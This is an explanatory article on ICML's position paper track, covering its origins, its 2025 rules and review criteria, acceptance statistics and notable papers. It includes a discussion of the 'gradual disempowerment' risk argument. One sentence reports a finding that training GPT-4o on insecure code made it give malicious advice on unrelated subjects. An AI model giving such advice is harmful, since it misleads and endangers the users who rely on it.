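# The ICML 2025 Position Paper Track: Rules, Reviewing and Results

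## Why ICML created a track for position papers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is a yearly conference on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. It began in 1980 as a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and became a full conference and took its present name in 1993. Researchers generally rank it with NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) as one of the field's most prestigious meetings. For its 2026 meeting in Seoul, ICML (2026) reported 24,661 submissions to the main track, 6,552 accepted papers and more than 20,000 in-person attendees.

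ICML's main track reviews and publishes ordinary research papers, which might present a new algorithm, a theorem, or a careful set of experiments. Since 2024, ICML has also run a separate track for position papers. A position paper argues for a view, usually about what the field should do, instead of reporting new research results. 2025 was the track's second year, though people often think it was the first.

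Machine-learning researchers publish most of their serious work at conferences, while in many other sciences a conference talk only previews a journal article. Other researchers review the full text of papers submitted to ICML, and accepted papers go into the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), a permanent open-access series. Hiring and grant committees look at these papers to see what a researcher has achieved, so what ICML will publish affects what people choose to write.

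### From submission to decision

ICML 2024, the first year of the position paper track, handled submissions in a fairly typical way. Authors uploaded papers of up to eight pages, plus unlimited references and appendices, to OpenReview, a website that manages submissions and reviews and publishes some of the reviews. In its call for papers, ICML set a deadline of 1 February and required double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. The organizers could desk-reject a paper that broke the rules, meaning they could turn it away without a full review.

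Reviewers, who are researchers in the field, read the remaining papers, score them and write comments. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a set of papers, then recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs, and the program chairs run the whole process. Authors can reply to their reviews before anyone makes a decision. *ICML 2024*, the announcement by that year's program chairs, Kolter, Heller and colleagues, scheduled one week for this author response, also called a rebuttal, and another week for discussion.

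ICML's area chairs have a heavy workload. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists 7,474 reviewers, 492 area chairs and 97 senior area chairs. A forum post in CSPaper's *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming!* puts that year's submissions at 9,473, or about nineteen for each area chair. Area chairs with that many papers rely on the written criteria and on whatever the reviewers could easily check.

ICML accepted about 27.5 percent of submissions in 2024. Authors present most accepted papers as posters, which they stand beside and explain to visitors. The committee marks a small share of the posters as spotlights, which it highly recommends, and picks an even smaller group as orals, which the authors present as talks.

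### Why an argument did badly in the main track

ICML told main-track authors in 2024 that accepted papers "must be based on original research and must contain novel results", whether theoretical or empirical. Reviewers would judge the results on how objectively the authors had established them, on their potential scientific and technological impact, or on both. Where appropriate, reviewers would also consider whether others could reproduce the results and easily get the code.

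A paper might argue that researchers should stop reporting a certain kind of score on benchmarks, the standard tests on which they compare systems. Its reasons may be excellent, but reviewers have to look for results, and the paper may have no experiment to reproduce or code to download. Evidence can support a claim about what people should do, but no measurement establishes it objectively. Without a track for position papers, a reviewer could agree with the whole argument and still have grounds to reject the paper.

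This way of thinking about papers was already old by 2024. In *ICML Posters and Scope*, John Langford, a program chair of ICML 2012, listed the conference's common types of paper as applications of machine learning to other subjects, new algorithms, comparisons of existing algorithms, new theory, and mixtures of these. His list did not include arguments about how the field should conduct itself. Langford allowed for exceptions, but reviewers would have to judge whether such a paper significantly furthered research into machine learning.

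That same year, ICML accepted at least one paper that was purely an argument. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Kiri Wagstaff (2012), then a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, complained that much of machine learning had lost its connection to problems that people outside the field care about. She called it a short position paper and stated that it contained no "algorithms, theorems, experiments, or results". Of the 152 papers she examined from the previous year's ICML, 148 included experiments, but only one interpreted its results in the context of the subject the data came from. She proposed that researchers aim instead at goals such as $100 million saved through better decisions, or a law that relies on a machine-learning analysis.

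Wagstaff put part of the blame on reviewing. She wrote that authors had to demonstrate a "machine learning contribution" to get a mainstream paper into ICML, and that reviewers often took this to mean a new algorithm or a new theoretical analysis. Reviewers accepted her own paper, which complicates her claim, because it shows that the main track could publish an argument twelve years before ICML had a track for position papers. But we can't tell from one acceptance how many similar papers reviewers rejected, or how many researchers never bothered to write one.

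*An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026), which examined 191 position papers from the two conferences, explains more fully why such papers are hard to review. It contrasts claims that can be tested by experiment with claims about what the field should prioritize. Someone can run an experiment to check whether a popular benchmark rewards models for exploiting a quirk in the data. But to judge whether the field should give priority to some neglected problem, a reviewer has to form a view about the long-run course of research, which is hard to defend in a written review.

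They argue that habit makes this worse. Machine-learning researchers see their field as experimental and expect benchmark numbers, error bars and ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed). Nobody can produce those for a line of research that does not exist yet. Junior researchers also have more to lose, because a hiring or tenure committee may read a proposal for a new direction as speculation, while a critique with measurements looks like a solid publication.

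Yang and colleagues offered these as explanations that fit the pattern they found, but did not test them separately. Their own data give little support to the explanation about reviewers. On a ten-point scale, papers proposing a new direction had an average rating of 6.29, nearly the same as the 6.24 for papers proposing a change to existing practice. But those ratings come from tracks designed for arguments and exclude rejected papers that were withdrawn from public view, so they can't show how main-track reviewers would have treated the same papers. The case against putting position papers in the main track doesn't really depend on these ratings, since the track's own rule required novel results.

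### The decision to set up a separate track

The ICML 2024 program chairs, Zico Kolter, Katherine Heller, Adrian Weller and Nuria Oliver, announced the position track in the autumn of 2023, shortly after issuing the call for papers. They wrote that machine learning had grown as a field and that "many of the most important discussions are happening outside of traditional technical papers". They wanted to encourage those discussions at the conference, along with "respectful exchanges of views". They did not specify which discussions they meant or where people were having them, so this claim is their judgment more than a documented finding.

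A separate track let ICML keep requiring novel results in the main track while giving reviewers of position papers different questions to answer. ICML could instead have tried loosening the main track's criteria.

Wagstaff became the track chair, responsible for the track's call, reviewing and decisions. By this time she was working on artificial intelligence policy in Washington as a congressional fellow for Senator Mark Kelly, and teaching at Oregon State University. Her biography in ICML's *Organizers* list mentions the 2012 paper and the new track in the same sentence. This doesn't prove that the paper led to the track, but the paper is a forerunner because it called itself a position paper, appeared in ICML's proceedings, and was written by the person who would later run the track.

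Wagstaff announced the track on a machine-learning mailing list on 20 December 2023, six weeks before the deadline. In *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023), she asked for papers that would stimulate "(productive, civil) discussion" on timely topics. Her suggestions included open-source versus closed-source models, the copyright status of training data, and the concerns of people working on AI ethics and AI safety. Her last suggestion, how the community could improve the beneficial impact of its work, closely resembles the concerns of her 2012 paper.

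On 10 January 2024, three weeks before the submission deadline, Wagstaff posted six review criteria: a clear position, support for it, significance, potential for discussion, clear writing, and attention to earlier work. The criteria did not include novel results. She also wrote that reviewers need not agree with a paper's position, which was sensible to state for a track meant to publish papers that people will argue about.

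The organizers were careful not to make the track an easier way into the conference. Kolter and colleagues promised to review position papers "within the normal process according to clear criteria", and ICML told authors that it anticipated similar acceptance rates in the two tracks, though it did not commit to a quota. As Wagstaff had noted in her paper, ICML experimented in 2010 with a looser model, a track of invited application papers that nobody reviewed. Running position papers that way would have saved a lot of work, but authors could not have presented their papers to hiring committees as peer-reviewed publications.

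### What the first year produced

ICML first ran the track in 2024, when it accepted 75 position papers and listed them in its fact sheet under the words "New Starting This Year!" When NeurIPS started a similar track a year later, it named ICML's 2024 track as its inspiration and credited Wagstaff and her team (NeurIPS, 2025).

It is less clear whether the 2,610 papers that people usually cite as ICML's total for 2024 include the 75 position papers. ICML's fact sheet lists "over 2600" main-track papers and the 75 position papers on separate lines, which suggests adding them together. But at least one position paper seems to be part of the 2,610. The CSPaper post breaks that total into 144 orals, 191 spotlights and 2,275 posters, and ICML's own list of 2024 orals includes a position paper by Florian Karl and colleagues, which argues that predictive performance alone is a poor guide to a publication's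 worth.

The published proceedings also mix position papers with research papers. In PMLR's *Volume 235* (2024), "Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims" appears between a paper on detecting errors in regression models and one on an optimization method, and only the first word of its title identifies it as a position paper. The 2,610 papers most likely include all 75 position papers, which would leave 2,535 ordinary research papers and mean that the fact sheet uses "main conference track" loosely.

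Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview*, a page of conference statistics, gives a higher total of 2,944 accepted papers out of 9,653 submissions, or 30.5 percent. It apparently counts the spotlights and orals twice. The 2,944 is the sum of 2,609 posters, 191 spotlights and 144 orals, but the poster figure alone nearly equals the full total of 2,610 accepted papers. The page's submission count is also 180 higher than the one used to calculate the 27.5 percent rate. Desk rejections or withdrawals might explain the gap, though neither source breaks its figure down.

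The forecast of similar acceptance rates is harder to check, because ICML's fact sheet doesn't give a submission count for the position track. If the track had matched the main track's 27.5 percent, 75 acceptances would imply about 270 submissions, but the true number could have been well above or below that.

The organizers treated accepted position papers as a full part of the conference. Amin Karbasi, one of the communications chairs, interviewed Wagstaff in Vienna for a video series on how ICML makes its decisions, collected in Smith's *Behind the scenes at #ICML2024* (2024). A position paper also won one of the year's Best Paper awards, according to the Vector Institute's *Vector researchers are presenting more than 50 papers at ICML 2024* (2024). The paper, co-written by Gautam Kamath, critically examines a popular way to protect privacy, which is to train a model on huge amounts of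 public data and then fine-tune it on sensitive data with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the model can reveal about any one person.

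## What counted as a position paper in 2025

For the track's second year, ICML described a position paper as "an argument for a viewpoint or perspective about what should be done". Wagstaff (2025) emphasized "should" with underscores in an email sent three weeks before the deadline, *Call for ICML Position Papers (due Jan. 30, 2025)*. ICML added that position papers generally look at machine learning as a whole.

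A position paper could contain experiments, even dozens of them, as long as they served as evidence for a view. A paper that described new research without advocating a position belonged in the main track.

ICML didn't mention surveys, which summarize what other researchers have found, but the same test excludes them. A survey of methods for removing private data from a trained model might be thorough and useful but still give readers nothing to disagree with. A paper that used the same material to argue that regulators shouldn't rely on those methods would be a position paper.

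ICML also held position papers to its usual standards of scholarship, so authors had to support their claims with evidence and reasoning, give the background, and cite other people's work.

### Where the position had to appear

Authors had to state their position in three places. The title had to begin with "Position:" and state the position. The abstract had to identify the paper as a position paper and summarize the position. ICML suggested the opening "This position paper argues that". The introduction had to state the position in bold.

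ICML illustrated the title rule with an invented field of research. "Position: Quantum Atelic Learning Methods Should Employ Psychic Insights" and "Position: Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning" were acceptable titles. Both state a view that a reader can disagree with, even without knowing what quantum atelic learning is. "Position: Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning" was not acceptable, because it only names a subject. "Position: A Perspective on Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning" was also unacceptable, because it doesn't state what the perspective is.

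Authors also had to include a section called "Alternative Views" that described and answered at least one viable position opposed to their own. ICML excluded strawmen, meaning weak versions of a view set up to be easy to refute.

On 28 January 2025, two days before papers were due, ICML amended the call to require that the section on opposing views be in the main body, not an appendix. ICML called this a clarification, and it does follow from the other rules. ICML had told authors that reviewers could ignore appendices and that anything critical to the evaluation belonged in the main body. A reviewer who skipped the appendix could otherwise have marked a paper down for lacking a section that it had. But ICML also automatically rejected any paper whose main body ran over eight pages, so an author who had put the opposing views in an appendix had two days to make room for them.

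Most other rules matched the main track's, including double-blind review and the deadlines. Position papers were exempt from reciprocal reviewing, the main-track rule that authors must also supply reviewers. Authors could also leave out the impact statement, a short account of a paper's possible effects on society. If ICML accepted the paper, they had to write a lay summary, a new requirement in both tracks.

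### The seven criteria

ICML gave reviewers seven criteria. The first, position, required a clearly stated view on a machine-learning topic. The view could be a call to action, a value statement, a policy proposal, a recommended change to how the field conducts and evaluates research, or an argument for or against a research direction. ICML excluded arguments for a particular algorithm or solution, presumably because researchers could otherwise turn any new-method paper into a position paper by arguing that others should adopt the method.

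A position paper had to support its position with clear reasoning, and with evidence "where appropriate". Reviewers of research papers had a more definite job. On their 2025 form, ICML asked whether clear and convincing evidence supported the claims and whether they had checked the proofs and experimental designs. A position paper arguing that companies should disclose their training data may contain no proofs or experiments, so its reviewer has to check whether the facts are right and whether the conclusion follows from them.

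To meet the significance criterion, a paper had to demonstrate that its topic was important, whether through its scope, impact, timeliness, risks or benefits. Discussion potential was a separate criterion, based on whether the topic would inspire constructive and useful discussion within the ICML community. A very important topic could still do badly on discussion potential if everyone at the conference already agreed about it.

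The alternative views section was both required and a review criterion, so reviewers judged its quality as well as its presence. The communication quality criterion covered organization and clear writing. The context criterion required papers to discuss relevant events as well as relevant literature. For example, a recent court ruling may matter more to an argument about copyright than anything a machine-learning researcher has published.

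ICML gave these criteria no numerical weights. Reviewers were to judge a paper primarily on whether it presented a compelling position that deserved more exposure in the field, "regardless of whether a reviewer agrees with the position".

### Judging a paper without agreeing with it

ICML already had a version of this rule in 2024, when it used the review form for position papers to tell reviewers not to comment on whether they agreed with the paper.

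The rule is easiest to follow when the reviewer and the author agree on the facts but want different things. A reviewer who opposes government licensing of AI models can still recognize a clear, well-researched argument for it.

Reviewers find it harder to set aside whether they agree with a paper when they judge its support. People often reject a conclusion because they think a step in the argument fails, and a failed step is a good reason to give a low mark for support. An outsider reading the review can't easily tell whether the reviewer found the flaw first or disliked the conclusion first. A reviewer who agrees with the conclusion may also fill a gap in the argument without noticing it.

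Significance is even harder to judge, because the main claim of some position papers is that a problem is important. A reviewer who thinks the problem is imaginary can't honestly give the paper a high mark for significance, however well written it is.

On the ten-point scale that ICML used in 2024, a paper's overall rating depended partly on the importance of its issue. A 7 was for "a solid argument" about an important issue that had received attention but remained unresolved. A 6 was also for "a solid argument", but about an issue of moderate importance. Two reviewers who agreed about the quality of the reasoning could therefore give different scores if they disagreed about how much the issue mattered. ICML reserved a 10 for outstanding arguments about urgent issues that affect society beyond the conference, and a 1 for papers that advocated no position.

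### What changed from 2024

The table compares the emails in which Wagstaff set out the 2024 call with the call that ICML published for 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | A compelling perspective that deserves more exposure | A compelling position that deserves more exposure, whether or not the reviewer agrees |
| Criteria | Six | Seven, with alternative views added |
| Areas a position might concern | Research, implementation, deployment, monitoring | Policy, implementation, deployment, monitoring |
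| Arguments about research | For or against a research priority | For or against a research direction, but not a particular algorithm or solution |
| Example replaced | A statement of concern about ICML's procedures | A policy proposal |
| Suggested topics in one year only | Strengths and limits of large language models; the shift to foundation models (large general-purpose models); trends in scholarship; concerns of the AI ethics and AI/AGI safety communities; misinformation; research priorities | Regulation; ethics of research; ethics of deployment; guidance for users; what the next generation of researchers needs to know; how the field conducts and evaluates research |

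ICML did not change the wording of the other five criteria. It also kept four of the ten suggested topics: data and copyright, privacy, open-source versus closed-source models, and the beneficial impact of the community's work.

The definition became narrower in 2025, when ICML asked for a view about what should be done. In announcing the 2024 track, Kolter and colleagues had welcomed papers that advocated a viewpoint, but also papers that "try to increase the discussion and exposure of a certain perspective". An even-handed essay drawing attention to a neglected question might have qualified in 2024 but would have had trouble in 2025.

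The biggest change for authors in 2025 was the Alternative Views requirement, which made them use part of their eight pages to discuss opposing views. ICML's 2024 review form had no question about opposing views, so authors could ignore them unless a reviewer decided that the omission weakened the support for the position.

The changes to the examples and topics did not exclude the subjects ICML had dropped. ICML described both lists as open-ended, and it still accepted papers on those subjects. The online computer science bibliography dblp, in *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), lists "Position: The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards" as an oral. The paper plainly concerns conference procedures, though it also fits an example that ICML kept, a recommended change to how the field evaluates research. Another oral argued that AI safety should prioritize the future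 of work, although ICML had removed the safety community from the suggested topics.

The title rule seems to have been only partly new in 2025. Published papers from 2024 already carry the "Position:" prefix, but ICML apparently did not insist that the rest of the title state a view. Neither Wagstaff's emails about the 2024 track nor ICML's instructions to authors that year contain the rule. A list of conference papers from Mila (2024), a research institute in Montreal, includes "Position: On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", which only names a subject after the prefix and closely resembles the bad examples in the 2025 call. ICML kept the title rule for 2026.

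### Accepted titles that don't fit neatly

Many of the papers accepted in 2025 have titles that describe how things are without stating what should be done. Only four of the twelve orals in dblp's list have "should", "need" or "demands" in their titles. Others have titles that make claims, such as "Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference". The spotlights include Andrew Gordon Wilson's "Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different", and the posters include "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment", by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors.

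These titles follow the title rule, which required authors to state a position but did not require the word "should". They fit the definition less well. One can defend them on the grounds that a factual claim often implies advice. If deep learning is less mysterious than researchers think, they should probably spend less effort looking for special explanations. But research papers also imply advice, so this defense makes the boundary between the tracks rather blurry. "Position: Spectral GNNs Rely Less on Graph Fourier Basis than Conceived", another accepted poster, could pass for the title of a main-track paper if you removed the first word.

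A few titles don't state a position. "Position: Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment" sounds like a survey, and it is hard to imagine anyone disagreeing with it. "Position: The Right to AI" only names a subject, much like "Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning". ICML accepted some papers with titles like these even though its rules required the title to state a position. The papers may well contain a definite position, since the rules also required one in the abstract and introduction.

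### A worked example: gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is a useful test of the criteria because it makes a forecast about civilization, which sets it far apart from an ordinary ICML paper. Its reasoning appears at greater length in a preprint, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), dated 29 January, the day before ICML's deadline.

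Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But they think a less visible reason matters more, that none of these systems can run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI systems come to do that work better or more cheaply, the government loses this reason to look after its citizens. This could happen without any AI rebelling, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

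The paper does well on the position criterion, and the title rule seems to have helped. The ICML title makes a claim, whereas the preprint's subtitle, "Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development", names a topic. The title's claim is also stronger than the abstract's, where the authors write only that the process "could" lead to catastrophe. The published abstract never identifies the work as a position paper, although ICML required this. The submitted version might have differed, since authors could revise their papers after acceptance, but the published abstract is nearly identical to the preprint's.

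The authors also say less about what should be done than about what might happen. In the preprint they propose measuring human influence, limiting the influence of AI through regulation and taxes, strengthening democratic institutions, and researching how to align a whole society of people and machines. They expect the limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. In the paper's lay summary, they concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

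A reviewer would have the most work to do in judging how well Kulveit and colleagues support their position. To show how much the economy now depends on people, they cite consumer spending, which makes up about 70 percent of US gross domestic product, and labor's share of GDP, which has been about 60 percent for over a century. To show what happens when that dependence weakens, they point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens because they need less from them.

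The rentier states are good evidence that the mechanism is real. They are weaker evidence for the catastrophe, because even an oil state needs human police and officials, while the authors predict what happens when a state needs almost nobody, a situation they acknowledge we have never seen. The last step of the argument, from losing influence to being unable to secure food and shelter, depends on further claims, for example that AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy. A reviewer could reasonably find the paper well argued and still think the catastrophe unlikely.

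The argument also requires an explanation of why people wouldn't use one system to repair another, which may be the strongest part of the preprint. If AI takes most jobs and the government taxes the profits to pay everyone an income, citizens will depend on the state for their living, but the state will no longer depend on them for revenue. The policy solves the economic problem by making people rely more on a government that has less reason to listen to them.

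If the argument is right, its significance is about as great as possible, because Kulveit and colleagues think the outcome could include human extinction. It also directly concerns ICML's own community, since they argue that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend, the aim of much technical safety research, would not be enough to prevent this. But a reviewer who thought the danger imaginary could hardly have given the paper a high mark for significance.

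We have some later evidence about discussion potential. One reader spent a couple of days on the preprint and, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, praised its point about culture, which is that harmful ideas have so far needed enough living, productive people to spread them, a limit that would disappear if machines could spread them instead. More than a year after the conference, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) was still criticizing gradual scenarios of this kind. However, ICML had asked about discussion within its own community, which a debate on safety websites doesn't quite show.

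The preprint lacks the Alternative Views section that the ICML version needed, but it answers objections as they arise. The most substantial objection, that the state, the market and culture might keep one another in check, is a viable opposing view. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between these systems can just as easily do harm, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape both policy and public attitudes. The more familiar fear of a sudden AI takeover would not have suited the section, because both that danger and the one the paper describes could be real.

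A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* raised a harder objection. Somebody, whether shareholders, taxpayers or corrupt politicians, would surely become enormously rich and go on choosing what to consume, so humans would still direct the economy, even if only a few of them did. The preprint partly answers this with the example of the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong starting position. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the comparison doesn't show that every human owner would lose out to machines. A demanding reviewer could have asked for a fuller answer.

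The preprint communicates well, with six numbered claims and similarly structured discussions of the economy, culture and the state. But it is about eighteen pages long before the references. ICML allowed eight pages for a submission and nine for the final version, so the authors had to cut more than half of it while adding a section.

For context, the paper covers philosophy, economics, history and earlier AI research, and it openly acknowledges how much of its argument others had anticipated. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, for example, had already described companies gradually handing control to automated systems under competitive pressure. This overlap might have raised doubts about novelty in the main track, but in the position paper track citing close predecessors could only help.

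## Who ran the 2025 track and what it accepted

Kiri Wagstaff stayed on as track chair for the second year, and Jerry Zhu joined her. Four program chairs ran reviewing for the whole conference. Wagstaff and Zhu invited submissions in *ICML 2025 Call for Position Papers (due Jan. 30, 2025)* on 7 December 2024, almost eight weeks before the deadline. Wagstaff's mailing-list announcement the year before had given authors six weeks.

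Authors submitted position papers through a separate OpenReview site, and ICML told them it would handle these papers separately from research papers. For both kinds of paper, the sites opened on 9 January 2025, abstracts were due on 23 January and full papers on 30 January.

Main-track reviewers then had from 13 February to 13 March to write their reviews. Authors could respond and discuss from 25 March to 8 April, and decisions came out on 1 May. Position papers probably followed the same calendar, since ICML had promised identical deadlines, but it published these dates only in its instructions for main-track reviewers.

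The two tracks also shared the same double-blind review rules. Authors could post a preprint under their own names before the decisions, as Kulveit and colleagues did with the longer version of their paper on gradual disempowerment. Authors could not advertise a preprint as an ICML submission until the decisions were out.

### Finding reviewers

ICML introduced reciprocal reviewing in 2025. Every main-track submission had to name an author who agreed to review for the conference, and anyone with four or more submissions also had to review. ICML could desk-reject papers that broke these rules, as well as papers by reviewers who missed their deadlines or wrote grossly inadequate reviews. Submitting a position paper did not make an author subject to these rules.

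Each main-track paper therefore usually added a reviewer, so the number of reviewers grew with the number of papers. Position papers added none, so Wagstaff and Zhu had to rely on invitations, volunteers or reviewers lent by the main track. They also had less leverage over bad reviewers who had no research paper under review.

ICML aimed to give each reviewer about five papers, and more than 99 percent of submissions had at least three reviews when the author response period began. At five papers per reviewer and three reviews per paper, 100 position papers would need about 60 reviewers, so the track didn't need a huge number of people.

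ICML didn't explain the exemption. The track may have been small enough to manage without compulsory reviewers. ICML is less likely to have been trying to spare the lawyers and social scientists who sometimes write position papers, because the rule already excused any paper without a qualified author. The arrangement presumably worked well enough, since ICML kept the exemption for 2026.

It is unclear whether the track had its own pool of reviewers in 2025. ICML's fact sheet for that year lists 10,943 reviewers, 1,161 area chairs and 155 senior area chairs, but doesn't give separate figures for position papers.

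*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which reports a reviewing experiment run with the organizers of ICML 2026, gives a clearer account of the following year. According to the paper, the two tracks had separate pools of reviewers and area chairs. In the main track, senior area chairs supervised the area chairs and helped the program chairs make the final decisions, while the two position track chairs supervised their area chairs and made the final decisions themselves. The separate site in 2025 suggests a similar arrangement, but the chairs could also have used that site with reviewers borrowed from the main track.

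ICML's general standard for reviewers was research experience equivalent to that of a second-year graduate student in machine learning or a related field, and two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. ICML didn't publish a different standard for reviewers of position papers. Someone could easily meet the general standard and know nothing about software licensing, the subject of one of the papers the track accepted.

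The evidence about the review form is also only indirect. ICML's published instructions contain the main-track form, which has questions about proofs and experimental designs and a final recommendation with five options, from reject to strong accept. Yang and colleagues found that reviewers in the position track also rated papers from 1 to 5. This scale allowed less fine distinctions than the ten-point scale used in 2024.

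### How many papers ICML accepted

ICML accepted 73 position papers in 2025, two fewer than in 2024, although the main track grew by a quarter or more. The dblp index lists 12 orals, 12 spotlights and 49 posters.

ICML's fact sheet does not include the number of position papers submitted, and its 27 percent acceptance rate is for the main track. According to an official email copied in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, ICML accepted 3,260 of 12,107 main-track submissions, or 26.9 percent, excluding desk-rejected papers. There is no good reason to assume that position papers had the same rate.

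Yang and colleagues searched OpenReview for position papers with a readable text and at least one complete review, and found 96 from ICML, 73 accepted and 23 rejected. At least 96 papers must therefore have reached reviewers. These counts would give an acceptance rate of 76 percent, which is surely far too high. Yang and colleagues warn against using their data this way because withdrawn and desk-rejected papers are missing.

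The track probably rejected many more papers than the 23 that are public. In 2025 ICML began publishing the reviews of all accepted papers, but it kept those of rejected papers private unless their authors opted to release them. If the position track followed the same rule, the 23 are only the papers whose authors opted in, and the full number of rejections could be many times larger.

At least seven of those 23 papers, including "Transformers Have the Potential to Achieve AGI", went on to the NeurIPS position track later in the year under the same or nearly the same titles. NeurIPS published the totals that are missing for ICML. It accepted 40 of the 496 papers it fully considered.

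ICML's position track received 743 submissions in 2026, according to Kim and colleagues. We can't estimate the 2025 number from this, because main-track submissions roughly doubled between the two years and nobody knows whether position papers grew at the same pace.

### A better chance of a talk

Accepted position papers were far more likely than accepted research papers to become talks. Twelve of the 73 position papers were orals, or 16 percent. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* counts 108 orals among the 3,260 main-track papers, or 3.3 percent. The two oral counts add up to the 120 in ICML's fact sheet, which is some evidence that they are right. Position papers made up about 2 percent of ICML's accepted papers and 10 percent of its talks.

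Spotlights can't be compared in the same way, because the main track counts some papers under two forms of presentation. dblp lists each position paper under only one. The main track's 313 spotlights and 2,947 posters add up to all 3,260 of its papers, so its 108 orals must also be counted as spotlights or posters.

The track's purpose and the schedule could explain the higher share of talks, even if reviewers didn't think more highly of position papers. The track was meant to start discussions, so the chairs had an obvious reason to put its papers in front of an audience. At least one session consisted of four position paper talks, and twelve talks are just enough for three sessions of that size. If the chairs had chosen orals at the main track's rate, they would have had two or three talks, too few for even one session.

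Wagstaff moderated one of these sessions. ICML's *Oral 1B Positions* lists it as "Better Ways to Do Machine Learning," scheduled for 10 to 11 a.m. on Tuesday 15 July, with 15 minutes for each talk. All four papers criticized how machine-learning researchers work but had little else in common.

The opening talk presented a paper on peer review that had won an Outstanding Position Paper award. Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar spoke next, about strange behaviors that researchers have found in neural networks. In one, called grokking, a network starts doing well on new examples long after it has fully learned its training examples. Jeffares and van der Schaar argued that many such behaviors have rarely appeared in real applications, so researchers shouldn't treat each one as a puzzle that needs its own solution. They still considered these behaviors useful as test cases for broader theories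 of deep learning.

Andrew Cullen and his co-authors then addressed certified robustness, methods that mathematically guarantee that small changes to an input won't change a model's answer. They warned that users may take "guaranteed" to mean secure, and that people deploying these methods have no clear criteria for choosing among them. In the last talk, Bruno Mlodozeniec, David Krueger and Richard Turner argued that researchers can answer questions about cause and effect with ordinary probability, without special notation or a special framework, if they write down "the probability of everything".

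The position paper talks competed for an audience with research talks in four other rooms during the same hour. While Cullen was scheduled to discuss security, Jan Betley and colleagues were scheduled to present in the exhibition hall their finding that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A research paper about grokking was scheduled in another room fifteen minutes later, half an hour after the start of Jeffares and van der Schaar's talk.

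### The award-winning paper on peer review

The award went to Jaeho Kim, Yunseok Lee and Seulki Lee for "Position: The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards". Their starting point is that major AI conferences now receive more than 10,000 submissions each. In an AIhub interview, *#ICML2025 outstanding position paper* (2025), Kim argued that the number of qualified reviewers has not kept pace and that most papers no longer get an adequate review.

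Their first proposal is to let authors grade their reviewers. The obvious danger is revenge, since an author who has just received a low score will be tempted to give one back. Kim, Lee and Lee would reduce this danger by releasing each review in two stages:

1. The authors see only the summary of their paper, its strengths and the reviewer's questions. They then grade how well the reviewer understood the paper, and can report signs that a language model wrote the review.
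2. Once they have done so, they see the weaknesses and the rating.

The second stage can follow immediately, so the conference would not need a longer calendar. Most reviewers handle several papers, so area chairs could also compare a reviewer's grades across papers to spot careless reviewing.

The scheme's main advantage also creates a drawback, because authors have to grade a review before reading its criticisms, which are the part most likely to be unfair. A reviewer could write a careful summary, earn a good grade and then dismiss the paper in two sentences. Asking for a second grade at the end would catch this, but it would also bring back the temptation to take revenge.

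The second proposal is to reward good reviewing. Reviewers with high grades would receive digital badges, such as "Top 10% Reviewer", to display on their OpenReview and Google Scholar profiles or their conference name tags. Over the longer term, they would build a "reviewer impact score" modeled on the h-index, a common measure of a researcher's influence. A researcher has an h-index of 12 if 12 of their papers have at least 12 citations each. The new score would be calculated the same way from the papers they had reviewed.

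Kim conceded in the interview that reviewers might write overly positive reviews to get better grades, and said the team was still looking for a remedy. The impact score seems weaker than the badges, because it depends on how famous a paper becomes, which usually has little to do with who reviewed it. ICML also lets reviewers bid for papers, so a reviewer could raise their score by bidding for fashionable topics without reviewing any better.

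ICML itself relied more on penalties that year. It threatened to reject negligent reviewers' own papers and asked area chairs to consider giving less weight to reviewers who never acknowledged the authors' response. But penalties can only enforce a minimum level of effort. They give reviewers no reason to spend extra time on a difficult paper, and the proposal is most persuasive on this point.

### What the papers were about

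The table sorts the 73 titles in dblp's list by subject. Each paper appears once, in the first row that fits its title, so a paper on medical benchmarks counts as evaluation even though it also concerns an application. Titles are a rough guide, and another reader would probably classify several papers differently.

| Subject | Orals | Spotlights | Posters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: benchmarks, metrics, experiments and other ways of testing systems | 3 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
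| Safety and security: preventing harm, attacks or loss of control | 3 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Law, policy and society: regulation, rights, fairness, privacy, politics and who benefits | 3 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Research culture: peer review and the field's goals | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Theory and explanation: why models work and how to explain them | 1 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Methods and applications: everything else | 1 | 2 | 14 | 17 |
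| Total | 12 | 12 | 49 | 73 |

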